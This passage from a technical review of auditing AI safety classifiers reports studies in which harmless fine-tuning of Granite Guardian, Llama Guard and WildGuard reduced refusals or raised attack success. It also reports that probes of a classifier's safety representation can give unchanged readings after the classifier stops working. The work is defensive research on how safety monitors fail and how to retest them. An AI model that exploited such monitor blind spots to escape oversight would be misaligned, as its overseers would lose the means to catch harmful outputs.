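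Invariance losses train the shared part to predict the label by itself and penalize it for predicting less well in some environments than in others. They don't need matched responses. Karlekar and colleagues tested three versions in CARE. Penalizing the gap between the worst environment's loss and the average loss raised the shared direction's average validation accuracy from 84.5 to about 89 percent, with gains in all ten settings. Penalizing the variance of the losses across environments raised it to about 88 percent. The third version, which encourages the same scaling of the scores to be best in every environment, lowered it to about 71 percent.

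These gains are only weak evidence of better separation. The validation data had the same correlations as the training data, so a shared direction could also improve by relying more on the environment. A developer who adds such a loss to LS-Guard should test it on subject models left out of training.

Whatever the training method, developers can publish the leakage they measure instead of calling the result disentangled. *TraceDiffusion* reports that its chosen penalty reduced the attribute encoder's success at identifying people from 7.6 to 4.1 percent, but also lowered AUROC on attributes by about 3 points. Farzam and colleagues propose setting a limit on leakage, which is sensible as long as developers measure it with probes instead of the squared dot product used in that proposal.

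### Checking again after fine-tuning

Any interpretation applies only to the weights that the auditor tested. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three safety classifiers on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca to imitate a company adapting a classifier to its own field. They compared last-layer activations on 20 harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning.

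| | Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Separation of harmful and harmless prompts | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Similarity to original geometry | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.83 |

Separation here is the distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the spread within the groups. CKA measures how similarly two networks arrange the same set of prompts.

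After only about 190 steps of fine-tuning with small adapters, several of Granite Guardian's measures fell to exactly zero and its output became incoherent. Hossain and colleagues argue that this classifier represents harm in a few directions, which fine-tuning overwrote. But the collapse is perhaps too complete for so little training, and a numerical fault in that one run could produce the same results, so repeating the run would be valuable.

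The refusal rates are also a crude measure. Hossain and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, although these models normally answer with safety labels. By that count, Llama Guard refused only one of the 20 prompts before fine-tuning and three afterward. A larger test of WildGuard used four benchmarks and had another classifier judge the outputs. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2 to 17.1 percent, which makes it more likely that the damage was real.

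WildGuard is the most useful case for an auditor, because fine-tuning made its behavior worse even though it separated harmful and harmless prompts slightly better afterward. Hossain and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning disrupted how the model turns its representation into a decision. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in general language models, where harmless fine-tuning left the safety representation in place but changed how late layers used it. A probe could therefore give the same reading even after a classifier stops working, so the auditor also has to rerun tests of the verdict.

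Hossain and colleagues reduced the damage by penalizing changes in activations along the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. Granite Guardian's refusal rate recovered to 75 percent, and the share of attacks that succeeded against WildGuard fell to 3.6 percent. But WildGuard's refusal rate recovered only to 20 percent, so retesting is still necessary with the penalty.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes harm probes that stayed fixed while LoRA training changed the language model beneath them. The probes' errors were larger after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400, so a small update isn't necessarily safe. Training on safety data also worsened the probes' performance more than training on general instructions, possibly because it moved harmless prompts toward the side that the probe treats as harmful.

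If the operator of a classifier like LS-Guard replaces only Claude's adapter, they need to rerun Claude's row and column of the swap matrix and the probes on the new adapter. If they change the shared adapter or the frozen model, they have to retest every model-specific adapter, because each one then receives different activations.
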